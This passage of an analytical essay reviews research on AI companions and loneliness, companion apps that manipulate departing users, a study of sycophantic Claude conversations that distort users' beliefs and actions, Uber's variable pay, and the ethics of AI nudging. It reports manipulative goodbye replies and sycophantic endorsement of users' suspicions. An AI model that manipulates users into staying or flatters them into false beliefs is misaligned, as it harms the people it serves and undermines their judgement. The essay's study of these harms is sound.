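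A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia had less encouraging results. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities: texting another first-year student they didn't know, talking to a chatbot designed to be a caring friend, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. The Indian Express' *Can AI fix loneliness?* reports that loneliness fell by 9% in that group and 2% in each of the others.

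Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers ask about loneliness. The students were in a better mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, and Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, has said that people feel less lonely if you ask them right after a conversation. A standard loneliness questionnaire on day 15 measures more lasting loneliness.

Li thinks the chatbot may have failed because students couldn't give it anything back. It expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students more often offered support in return when their partner was a person. A simpler explanation is that another first-year student can become a friend. After two weeks of texting, a student may have somebody to sit with at lunch. To separate the two explanations, researchers could pair students with people in another city whom they will never meet.

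The most recent favourable report comes from researchers at the universities of Durham, Cardiff and Manchester. Infobae's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial podría ayudar a aliviar la soledad* (November 2026) describes one qualitative study and four quantitative ones, with 1,447 participants in the UK and US. The researchers asked users which companion apps they used and how the conversations felt. Users who found their companion attentive, non-judgmental and responsive reported a stronger sense of belonging and higher self-esteem, which were in turn associated with less loneliness. The researchers call this perception "synthetic mindfulness".

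Durham University Business School's *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* makes a causal claim in its title, but its text reports that these experiences were "associated with lower levels of loneliness". In the last study, belonging and self-esteem statistically accounted for the whole link between the companion's perceived qualities and loneliness. The same pattern could appear if causation ran the other way, because someone with good friends and high self-esteem may find an app kinder than an unhappy person would. The analysis also compares users who think well of their companion with users who don't, so it provides better evidence about which companions might help than about whether having one is better than having none.

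Neither Infobae nor the university's press release reports how long the researchers tracked the relief. Varqa Shamsi Bahar, who led the work, suggests companions for temporary loneliness, such as after a move to a new city, and warns against using them as a long-term substitute for people. The advice is sensible, but to test it, researchers would need to follow people through a move and for some time afterwards.

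Adevărul's *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the longest study, which followed more than 2,000 people for a year and questioned them every three months. In this study, by contrast, people who talked to chatbots more were lonelier in the following period, and lonelier people were more likely to go back to chatbots. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, says that changes in chatbot use seem to have only a small effect on loneliness. The researchers did not assign participants to use chatbots, so even this small effect is uncertain.

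### Conditions under which harm appeared

Four conditions recur in this research, but random assignment supports some much better than others.

| Condition | Evidence of harm | Did researchers assign it at random? |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Less willingness to repair a quarrel, in Cheng and colleagues; less satisfaction with other people, in Ibrahim and colleagues | Yes |
| Heavy use | More loneliness and dependence and less socialising, in Fang and colleagues | No, participants chose how long to talk |
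| Prior vulnerability | More dependence among people who had used companion apps before, in Fang and colleagues | No, people arrived with it |
| Displacement of other people | Less relief from a chatbot than from a person, in the trial described by UBC News | In part: chance decided who got a person, but not whether chatbot users gave up seeing people |

Heavy use may matter because familiarity makes people feel closer to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, had information about the person from a survey, or had neither. Repeated conversations changed how close people felt to the chatbot more than its information about them did. But everyone had the same number of sessions, so the study didn't test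 whether more sessions cause more closeness. An app's design can also affect how long people stay, for example through the messages it shows when they try to leave.

The evidence on vulnerability is mixed. Stanford researchers studied more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and found that intense use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. PhillyVoice reported this correlation under a headline that suggests causation, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026).

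Researchers can assign people to receive flattery and check whether it affects vulnerable people more. Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effect among people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities. Cheng and colleagues also found that approval affected people with many different traits. A developer who protected only lonely users from flattery would therefore leave most of the affected people unprotected. But the researchers deliberately avoided serious distress, so their trials can't show how a flattering chatbot affects someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

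Displacement can mean seeing people less or valuing them less. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants valued other people less after three weeks of flattery from an AI, but did not find that they saw them less. Fang and colleagues found that heavier users also saw people less, but this is a correlation, and an event such as a partner moving out could explain both the heavier use and the reduced contact.

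The harm from displacement depends on what the chatbot replaces. For a student with hundreds of classmates nearby, an evening with a chatbot may replace a conversation that would have done her more good. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the British Columbia trial, says companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. A widower who would otherwise watch television alone loses no time with other people by using a chatbot. Researchers could recruit people like him, compare a companion app with a weekly call from a volunteer and with no help at all, and ask participants a year later how many people they still see.

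## What deployed systems have been observed to do

A trial can show what happens when a chatbot flatters someone, but not how often the chatbots already in use flatter people. Trials also can't involve high stakes for participants, since no ethics committee would let researchers cut drivers' pay at random for a year. To study these questions, researchers have to observe systems that companies have released.

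Observations of deployed systems usually lack a comparison group. If drivers earn less after a company changes its pay software, nobody can see what the same drivers would have earned without the change.

Several popular companion apps put emotional pressure on users who say goodbye. Conversations that seriously threaten a user's judgement appear to be rare with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, although users tend to rate the risky ones highly. Uber drivers in the UK earned less per hour after the company began to vary their pay from trip to trip. AI agents have offered people jobs, but there is little evidence that they have paid for much work.

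### Companion apps and goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 12% and 23% included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to have one.

The researchers then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the app's reply.

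Five of the apps used what the researchers call emotional manipulation in 374 of 1,000 replies. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, used it in none of its 200 replies, so a companion app can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

The replies classed as "manipulation" range from "You're leaving already?", which a party host might say, to ones in which the character grabbed the user by the arm and said she wasn't going anywhere.

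The paper's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but a model wrote the user's side of every conversation, so the audit can't show whether the replies keep anyone in the app. To test that, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion chatbot and had 1,161 US adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Participants then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies, supposedly from an app they were using, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

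| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time before leaving | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
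| Suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The most effective reply to a user's goodbye was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it sent another 3.6 messages on average, compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the reply worked equally well after a five-minute conversation, so its effect doesn't depend on a long relationship.

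These effects are large in relative terms because hardly anyone writes back after "Goodbye and take care". The longest average delay was only about a minute and a half. The neutral reply also gave people nothing to respond to, while the others contained a question, an accusation or a promise. A fairer comparison would include a harmless question, such as whether the user wants a reminder tomorrow.

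People who stayed longer weren't necessarily enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the participant said again that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Guilt explained none of the effect, but curiosity appeared to keep people talking after the hint. After the more forceful replies, angry participants wrote more but didn't stay longer, probably because they were telling the chatbot off.

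The forceful replies made people want to abandon the app, but the hint did not. A company that tracked only cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove the hint, even though it delays users the most. However, participants judged a single message from an imaginary app, and a regular user might tire of a nightly hint that the companion has more to say.

Neither the audit nor the experiments show real users staying in a commercial app because of these replies. The audit tested real apps but simulated the users, and the experiments had real people talk to the researchers' own chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues also don't know where the replies come from. Developers may have written them into the instructions, or training for engagement may have produced them. On services where users create the characters, the creator may have wanted a clingy one.

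### Children's use of companions

All the participants in these experiments were adults, but many chatbot users are not. *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, appeared in November alongside new surveys of children and adults.

According to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults. More than half of these children used chatbots for schoolwork. Only 9% had used one for company or someone to talk to, which is about 7% of all children that age. Roleplay was more common, with 35% of chatbot users aged 13 to 17 saying they had tried it.

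Of the children who went to a chatbot for advice or for someone to talk to, 29% said they did so because chatbots are always available or respond more quickly than friends do. Among adult chatbot users, 12% had interacted with an AI character, and half of those felt emotionally connected to it.

It is unclear whether companionship of this kind is becoming more common among children. Six months earlier, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* reported that 11% of all 8- to 17-year-olds had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". That is higher than the November figure, but the questions were different, so the difference doesn't show a decline. Children also may not think of a homework chatbot as company, even if they tell it about their day.

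A survey can show how many children confide in chatbots, but not whether doing so helps them, since lonely children may be more likely to confide in one.

Audits give some idea of what a child could encounter. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue held 180 conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in thirty replies from the mainstream systems received a high-risk rating. Companion apps did worse than general assistants, and the risk rose as conversations went on. The researchers did not observe any children.

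Children can also get into apps meant for adults. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that none of the four companion services it questioned had robust age checks. Character.AI has since removed chat for under-18s. The change was large enough that researchers could study what those teenagers did next.

### Conversations that could distort a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

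They wanted to know how often Claude leaves people "situationally disempowered", by which they mean less able to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. This can happen in three ways:

- **Beliefs.** The person comes to believe something false about reality.
- **Value judgements.** The person adopts a judgement that doesn't reflect her own values.
- **Actions.** The person does something that doesn't fit her values, or has it done for her.

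In one hypothetical example, a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, and send one that doesn't express what she thinks.

It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these distortions. A conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if, for instance, Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. The researchers counted a distortion as having happened only if the transcript contained signs of it, such as the user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

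The 1.5 million conversations were too many for a person to read, and privacy rules would have prevented it, so two Claude models analysed them. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure.

#### How often it happened

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. A trial like the AI Security Institute's, in which 2,302 people had one conversation each, would be expected to include about two cases of the most common kind. That is too few to study, which is the main reason for using observational data here.

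The overall rate understates the risk for people who ask about their private lives. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

In 0.048% of conversations there were signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% there were signs that they had acted out of line with their own values. No cases were found of users adopting distorted value judgements. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude had agreed with their suspicions. Others sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and said of the message, "it wasn't me".

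Claude distorted users' beliefs most often through sycophancy, in which a user offered a suspicion, Claude endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement. It rarely did so by inventing facts. Claude distorted users' actions usually by writing them a complete script. People asked what to say to someone they were dating, copied the answer and returned for the next line.

Not all of this is bad. Someone who writes badly or is writing in her third language may express herself better with a script. Sharma and colleagues compare the potential for disempowerment to a patient's reliance on her doctor, which creates a risk but is often sensible.

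#### How users rated these conversations

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed a distorted action or value judgement, often because the user had already expressed regret.

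This matches what Cheng and colleagues found when they assigned people to an approving chatbot. It also shows why a company can't rely on ratings to detect the problem, since a person who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. They may have liked these conversations because Claude was warm or quick rather than because it agreed with them.

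Anthropic trains Claude partly with a preference model, software that predicts which replies people would favour and supplies a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented situations designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common, whereas users' ratings seem to favour them.

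#### How far to trust the figures

The grading is the weakest part of the study. More than 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Grading errors also matter more because severe cases are rare. If the grader wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the reported figure. The grader also came from the same model family as the chatbot, so it might treat the same kinds of agreement as harmless.

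Sharma and colleagues suggest that their figures for actual distortions are probably too low. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they would miss a user who lost a friend after sending a message and never told Claude. That reasoning is sound as long as the grader wrongly flagged few conversations.

The lack of a comparison group matters most for explaining the trend over time. In the rated conversations, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have caused part of the increase. But it was spread over months, and more vulnerable people may have begun using Claude or rating its answers. Anthropic could test the models' effect by giving some users the old model and others the new one during the same weeks.

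### Pay that changes from trip to trip

Pay-setting software can influence when and where people work without giving them orders. Suppose drivers are scarce around a station at six in the evening. If the software offers £16 for a trip that normally pays £12, some drivers will head there and others who had planned to go home will keep working.

A bonus has more effect as a driver gets closer to earning it. Say she will receive £50 if she completes 40 trips by Sunday night. After ten trips, the bonus may be too far off to matter. After 37, each of the last three trips is worth almost £17 on top of the fare, so she will probably accept trips she would otherwise refuse.

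Variable pay also makes it harder for a driver to tell whether she chose well. She sees what she earned at the station, but not what she would have earned at the airport. People in the two-squares experiment had the same problem, and software exploited it to steer them. One lucky fare at the station might bring a driver back for weeks, whether or not the company intended it.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when Uber changed how it pays drivers in the UK. Fares used to depend on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary independently, depending on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

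Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. The Oxford researchers therefore relied on data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Some 258 drivers contributed their records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

#### What happened to hourly earnings

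Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber pays drivers for the time they spend carrying passengers and driving to pick them up. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that working time also includes waiting for a trip with the app switched on. On that definition:

pay per hour logged in = pay per hour on trips × share of logged-in time spent on trips

Here "on trips" includes the drive to the passenger. A driver who makes £24 an hour on trips, and is on them three quarters of the time, earns £18 an hour. If she spends more time waiting and is on trips only 65% of the time, she earns £15.60 an hour, even though her trips pay as well as before. Uber doesn't pay for the extra waiting, and having more drivers on standby helps it serve passengers quickly.

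Binns and colleagues found that drivers spent more time waiting after the change. Their hourly pay, as Uber defines it, also fell, after staying roughly flat since 2016 when adjusted for inflation. A few drivers earned more per hour, but most earned less. Passengers paid higher prices, while Uber's median share of the fare rose, and its share reached 50% on some trips.

Pay also became harder to predict from earlier, similar trips. Any new formula would have caused some of this, but drivers still lost whatever they had learned over the years about which trips were worth taking.

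Uber had already responded to press reports that it sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare. A spokesman said such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its share had "remained stable for many years". The first statement is compatible with the Oxford data, because Uber can take half of one fare and much less of the next. The second is harder to reconcile with a rising median. Since December 2024 Uber has shown drivers its average share for each week, but not its share of each trip.

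The figures come from Uber's own systems, so unhappy drivers can't have exaggerated them. But drivers who share their data with a campaigning organisation may have done worse than others, and the researchers openly supported the drivers' cause. The study also compares the years before and after the change, without a group of drivers who stayed on the old system. If more people started driving for Uber at the same time, waits would have grown even without the change. Comparing London with a city where Uber introduced dynamic pricing later would help to separate the effect of the pricing from the effect of extra drivers.

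Even so, these data cover years of people's actual income. The payment trials could measure precisely how an extra two dollars changes a step count, but not what happens to someone who has to live on what the software offers.

### AI agents that hire people

Uber's software sets pay for work that passengers have requested. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, the customers are supposed to be AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for their owners. People list their skills and location, and an agent can hire them for tasks that require a body.

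*RentAHuman*, a company profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, claims 500,000 users and monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that when RentAHuman claimed more than 70,000 registered people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles.

Many of the advertised tasks were a kind of publicity. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions an offer of $100 for holding up a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign". According to Landes, 30 people applied for a more ordinary task, collecting something from a post office for $40, but it had still not been done.

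Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks posted on the site more systematically. Only 99 (32.7%) had arrived through the channels that software uses. People probably entered most of the others by hand, and may have been responsible for some of the 99 too. The researchers also found six kinds of abuse among the postings, including requests involving impersonation and fraudulent credentials.

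Those are offers, and there is much less evidence of payment. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, summarises an investigation by the German weekly *Die Zeit*, whose reporter contacted hundreds of users and found nobody who had received a job. It also casts doubt on the best-known success story, a bot called Memeothy that had reportedly hired several people.

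Some job-seekers paid the site $10 a month for "verification", which was supposed to show their profiles to agents more often. Two thousand such subscribers would produce the $20,000 a month that the company advertised, so that figure isn't evidence that any agent paid for work.

The prospect of pay has clearly led people to sign up, apply for jobs and buy subscriptions. It is still unknown whether AI agents can get people to do much in the physical world. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow until the task is complete, so its records should show which tasks agents have paid for.

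## Ethical arguments about nudging by AI systems

A companion app that delays a user's goodbye and a text message that gets a patient vaccinated may rely on similar psychology, so we can't judge whether a nudge is acceptable from the fact that it works. The best-known defence of nudging comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who were thinking of cafeterias and pension plans. Their defence only partly holds when the designer is a learning system, because such a system can often stay neutral or ask users what they want, and users can't easily see what it is doing. But it could also spare people whom a uniform nudge would harm.

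### The case for nudging

In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put something first. She could choose the food she thinks is best for the customers, arrange the dishes at random, try to make people as obese as possible, or offer what they would choose on their own. If what people choose depends on the order, she can't follow the last policy, even though it sounds the most respectful. Sunstein and Thaler think she should try to make her customers better off, for example by putting fruit before the desserts.

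A cafeteria director who places fruit ahead of cake so that people eat better is practising libertarian paternalism. The approach is paternalistic because the director influences people's choices for their own good, and libertarian because anyone can still take the cake. The argument for it has three premises: somebody has to present the options in some way, people make predictable mistakes, and a nudge leaves them free to reject it.

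Research on American workplace pensions shows how much the presentation of a choice can affect what people choose. When a company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out, initial participation rose from 49% to 86%. Most of them also kept the default contribution rate of 3%, which fewer than 1% of earlier recruits had picked. Either they had no firm view about how much to save, or they had one and never acted on it.

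Sunstein and Thaler define a mistake as a decision that leaves a person worse off and that she would change if she had complete information, unlimited mental abilities and perfect willpower. Some people think such mistakes justify going beyond nudges to mandates and bans. Sunstein (2026) calls these people coercive paternalists in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*. Libertarian paternalists answer that planners make mistakes too, and that the freedom to refuse protects people from confused or self-serving plans.

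### When the designer is a learning system

Options on a screen have to be arranged somehow, just as dishes in a cafeteria do, but that justifies less than it seems to. Sunstein and Thaler doubt that anyone would advocate a random order. In a cafeteria with one line for everybody, a random order would favour whichever dish happened to come first. But a site that compares three phone contracts can easily shuffle them for each visitor, so that each contract comes first a third of the time. This evens out the advantage among the contracts, although every visitor still sees one before the others. Shuffling a million videos would be useless because a viewer might never reach one she liked.

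The system can also ask users to choose. Sunstein and Thaler object that some people don't want to choose, so forcing them to do so is itself paternalistic. This objection would be serious for an app that asked fifty questions a day, but software can ask once, remember the answer and let the user skip the question. In the pension research, requiring employees to decide led to more enrolment than leaving them to opt in, though less than automatic enrolment.

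A company has to put something at the top of the screen, but it can choose what to put there without studying what each user did at eleven o'clock on the last thirty nights. Because personalisation is avoidable, it needs a separate justification.

The best argument for nudging by AI systems is that people differ in the mistakes they make. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) cites evidence that calorie labels have more effect on people with good self-control than on the people who most need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample was willing to pay about $1 to avoid seeing them. A nudge can therefore improve the average diet and still do more harm than good. Unlike a printed label, an AI system could learn who wants the warning and benefits from it, and show it only to them.

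To do this, the system has to know which choices are mistakes, and even economists disagree about that. In one study Sunstein cites, car buyers acted as if a dollar of future fuel costs were worth only 16 to 39 cents today, even after those costs had been discounted at 4%. If a car cost $2,000 more than its rival but saved $5,000 in fuel, discounted at the same rate, these buyers would value the saving at between $800 and $1,950, so they would turn the car down and miss a net saving of $3,000. But other studies find that buyers pay close attention to fuel costs, and a buyer may prefer the rival for another reason, such as its seats. A system that has only the purchase record can't distinguish such a preference from a mistake.

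In Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria example, a customer can refuse the nudge towards fruit with one decision, by taking the cake. A learning system can respond to a refusal by trying another time of day, picture or wording. The user keeps all her options and each refusal takes a second, but she may have to refuse several times a day for years. To be free in the sense Sunstein and Thaler intend, she needs an easy way to stop the whole series of prompts as well as the latest one.

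### Influence in the dark

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) argues that nudges typically "work best in the dark". If a school tells its students that it has rearranged the food to improve their diets, the new order may have less effect. A student who takes a carrot because it came first is acting on something she wouldn't accept as a reason for eating carrots. Bovens concludes that her choice is not fully autonomous.

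Bovens distinguishes openness about the type of influence a government uses from openness about each particular use, or token. Announcing the type isn't enough, because most people would object to subliminal pictures of people happily eating carrots in television programmes even if the government had announced that it used them. Bovens doesn't demand a label on each nudge, which might defeat its purpose, but a watchful person must be able to spot each one and expose it if the government goes too far. Subliminal images fail this test because nobody can spot them without special equipment.

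De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, challenge one reason for wanting nudges to be transparent. They argue that a nudge can be easy to resist even if the person can't easily find out about it. A student who hates carrots, for instance, won't take them no matter where the school cafeteria puts them. There is also some evidence that nudges can still work when people are told about them, although most of the experiments tested online defaults with little at stake.

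These replies don't remove the need for openness, because Bovens also wants citizens to be able to catch a government that abuses its power. The person who hates carrots resists the nudge, but if she doesn't know about it, she can't report it.

Personalised software makes this kind of checking much harder. Everyone in the cafeteria sees the food in the same order, while each user of a personalised feed sees only her own version. She can't tell what the system would have shown her if it had known nothing about her, or what it showed her neighbour. A company could come closer to Bovens's standard by giving users a record of what it varied and why, and a button that displays the unpersonalised order.

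### The hypernudge

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software continuously updates and tailors to the individual. Not all digital nudges are hypernudges. *How do Decision Support Systems Nudge?* (Pedrazzoli, D'Asaro and Badino, 2023) distinguishes ordinary nudges that happen to be digital, such as a pre-ticked box, from nudges that depend on data about the user, such as a personalised ranking. It adds a third kind in which an artificial agent does the nudging, for example when a chatbot steers a user's answer by how it words the question.

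Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, suggests that using AI to influence people's decisions may be more alarming than using it to make decisions about them. One reason for concern is that a hypernudge, which adapts to each person, may change before anyone complains, whereas people have time to notice a fixed nudge, argue about it and get used to it. A hypernudge can also target each person at the hour when they are least able to refuse.

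A defender can point out that personalisation also lets a system leave people alone when they don't need help. Nudges outside the laboratory also usually have small effects, as in the vaccination trials. This is a good defence of a health service that sends one message a year, but it is less reassuring about a service that controls everything on the screen and can try many times, because software in that position had much larger effects in the laboratory.

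### Loss of practice

Bovens also worries that people who rely on nudges will take less responsibility for their own welfare, which he calls infantilisation. He compares nudging to a teacher raising her voice. It works at first, but she may have to shout louder each time, and the children might have listened better if she had never started. Similarly, a user whose phone tells her when to walk, eat and sleep may be healthy but not know how to manage without it.

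*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) treats nudging as an early sign of a larger temptation to let technology rule us because it chooses better than we do. The more often the system is right, the harder it is to justify ignoring it.

Someone who eats the carrots for a month may instead come to like them and then choose them without any help. Bovens accepts that this is possible and that only evidence can settle how often each outcome occurs. Some decisions also aren't worth practising, such as setting up a pension, which most people do only a few times in their lives.

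A learning system could deal with this problem better than a cafeteria can. It could send fewer prompts as the user improves, and occasionally stop for a week to see how she manages without them. But a company that earns money from every visit has little reason to help users need it less.

### What clicks reveal

Libertarian paternalists want to help people get what they would want on reflection. According to Bovens, a nudge can do this when a person doesn't know enough, keeps putting the decision off, gives in to temptation, or is squeamish. A squeamish person may, for example, be willing to donate her organs but dislike thinking about it.

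In two other situations, the nudge goes against what the person wants on reflection. She may rightly believe that she won't regret a choice most people regret, or the nudge may benefit society at her expense.

The same record of clicks can have different explanations. A man who ignores every prompt to save more may be procrastinating, or he may be seriously ill and want to spend his money while he can. If he is ill, a system that assumes he shares the typical user's regrets will push him the wrong way.

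Asking people afterwards whether they are satisfied is a limited way to judge a nudge. If preferences depend partly on how a system presents the options, the nudge may have changed what people like, and their approval would then be partly a result of the nudge.

Defenders of nudging can reply that clicks aren't the only evidence of what users want. The system can ask people about their goals in advance, at a calm moment, and check again months later. Their answers can also be unreliable, since people may say they want documentaries and never watch one. But if a user says in January that she wants to drink less, drinks less after the reminders start, and is still glad in June, defenders can cite all of this as well as her clicks.

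### Single nudges and concentrated power

These objections mostly concern what a nudge does to the person who receives it. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that such objections are often weaker than they look, and that the more serious problem is the power automated influence gives the companies that run it.

One example is the badge that Amazon puts on products covered by Prime, its subscription service. A shopper who needs a kettle might notice the badge, choose a kettle that will arrive the next day and be pleased with it. It is hard to say how Amazon has wronged her, since the nudge was visible and she could have ignored it.

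If millions of people make purchases like hers, sellers without the badge lose customers, some of Amazon's competitors close, and Amazon gains more control over what everyone else sees and buys. No shopper has a complaint about her kettle, but together they have helped concentrate power in a way that none of them chose. This also weakens a safeguard in Sunstein and Thaler's original argument for nudging. They expect competition to restrain a cafeteria director who serves her customers badly, but it can't once the other cafeterias have closed.

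Benn and Lazar apply the same reasoning to politics. An influence that changes one vote in 500 has little effect on most of the people it reaches, but among ten million voters it changes 20,000 votes, which could decide a close election. They call this "stochastic manipulation" because the effect on any one person is a matter of chance, while the effect on the group can be substantial.

Individual consent doesn't solve the problem. According to Benn and Lazar, a company may need data from only about a fifth of the population to train a model that infers sensitive facts about everybody else. It can base those inferences on details people can't avoid sharing, such as browser type. A user who refuses to share more therefore gains little privacy, and if she needs the internet for her job, she can't realistically stay offline.

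Benn and Lazar's argument is convincing about power but may understate the harm to individuals. It relies partly on evidence that online advertising seldom changes what a particular person does, but conversations with recent chatbots have stronger effects, at least for a while. Benn and Lazar also hold that an attempt to manipulate someone shows less disrespect if it is unlikely to succeed. That is debatable when a company sends the message to millions of people and knows that thousands will fall for it.

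They acknowledge that their objection is hard to act on. Restraining the companies requires somebody with even more power, and they think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be worse.

### Boosting and choice engines

Boosting means building a person's skill at making a decision instead of changing how the options appear. For example, miles per gallon can mislead car buyers about fuel savings. Over 10,000 miles, replacing a car that does 10 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 500 gallons. Going from 25 to 50 saves only 200, although it sounds like the bigger improvement. An AI tutor could teach a buyer to divide the distance by the miles per gallon, and she could then compare the fuel use of any two cars without its help.

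A boost requires time, a willing learner and a skill that can be used elsewhere. The developer of an AI tutor would have to judge it by what people can do after they stop using it. Boosting may fail the people who most need help, since they may be too tired or busy for a lesson. It may also not change what people do. Sunstein mentions research in which buyers who received careful information about fuel economy chose the same cars as before. Perhaps they already knew enough, or understood the costs and still gave them too little weight.

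Sunstein defines a choice engine as a tool that uses information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. It might ask a car buyer how far she drives and what she cares about, then rank cars as good, better and best for her. If she agrees, it could also factor in the damage from carbon emissions. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that such engines can preserve people's autonomy and respect their dignity while helping them overcome bias and missing information.

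Some AI choice engines would leave people freer than others. A mild one only offers a menu. A moderately paternalistic one, in Sunstein's terms, puts obstacles in the way of bad choices, such as extra clicks or a prompt asking the user to confirm. These obstacles can stop being nudges if they become a nuisance. A highly paternalistic engine forbids every option except the one it recommends.

A good choice engine needs accurate information about the user, and its operator must not profit from a particular answer. It can fail in several ways:

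- It may be crude, relying on a few facts such as age and income and giving everyone in the group the same advice.
- It may have biases of its own, since language models show some of the same ones as people.
- Its owner may use what it learns about people's weaknesses to sell to them. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten techniques, along with some remarks about ethics.

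He therefore wants updated consumer protection law. For example, regulators could restrict hidden fees and options that are plainly worse than another option on offer.

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". People have the strongest reason to stop deciding for themselves when the engine is honest and accurate, so rules against dishonest sellers don't address this danger. If most of a country used the same engine, its owner would also have the kind of power that worries Benn and Lazar. Boosting avoids much of this, so it seems better for decisions that people face often and want to understand. A choice engine is probably more useful for a rare and complicated purchase, especially if users can see its reasons and compare it with a competing engine.

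### Whose goal, and who chose it

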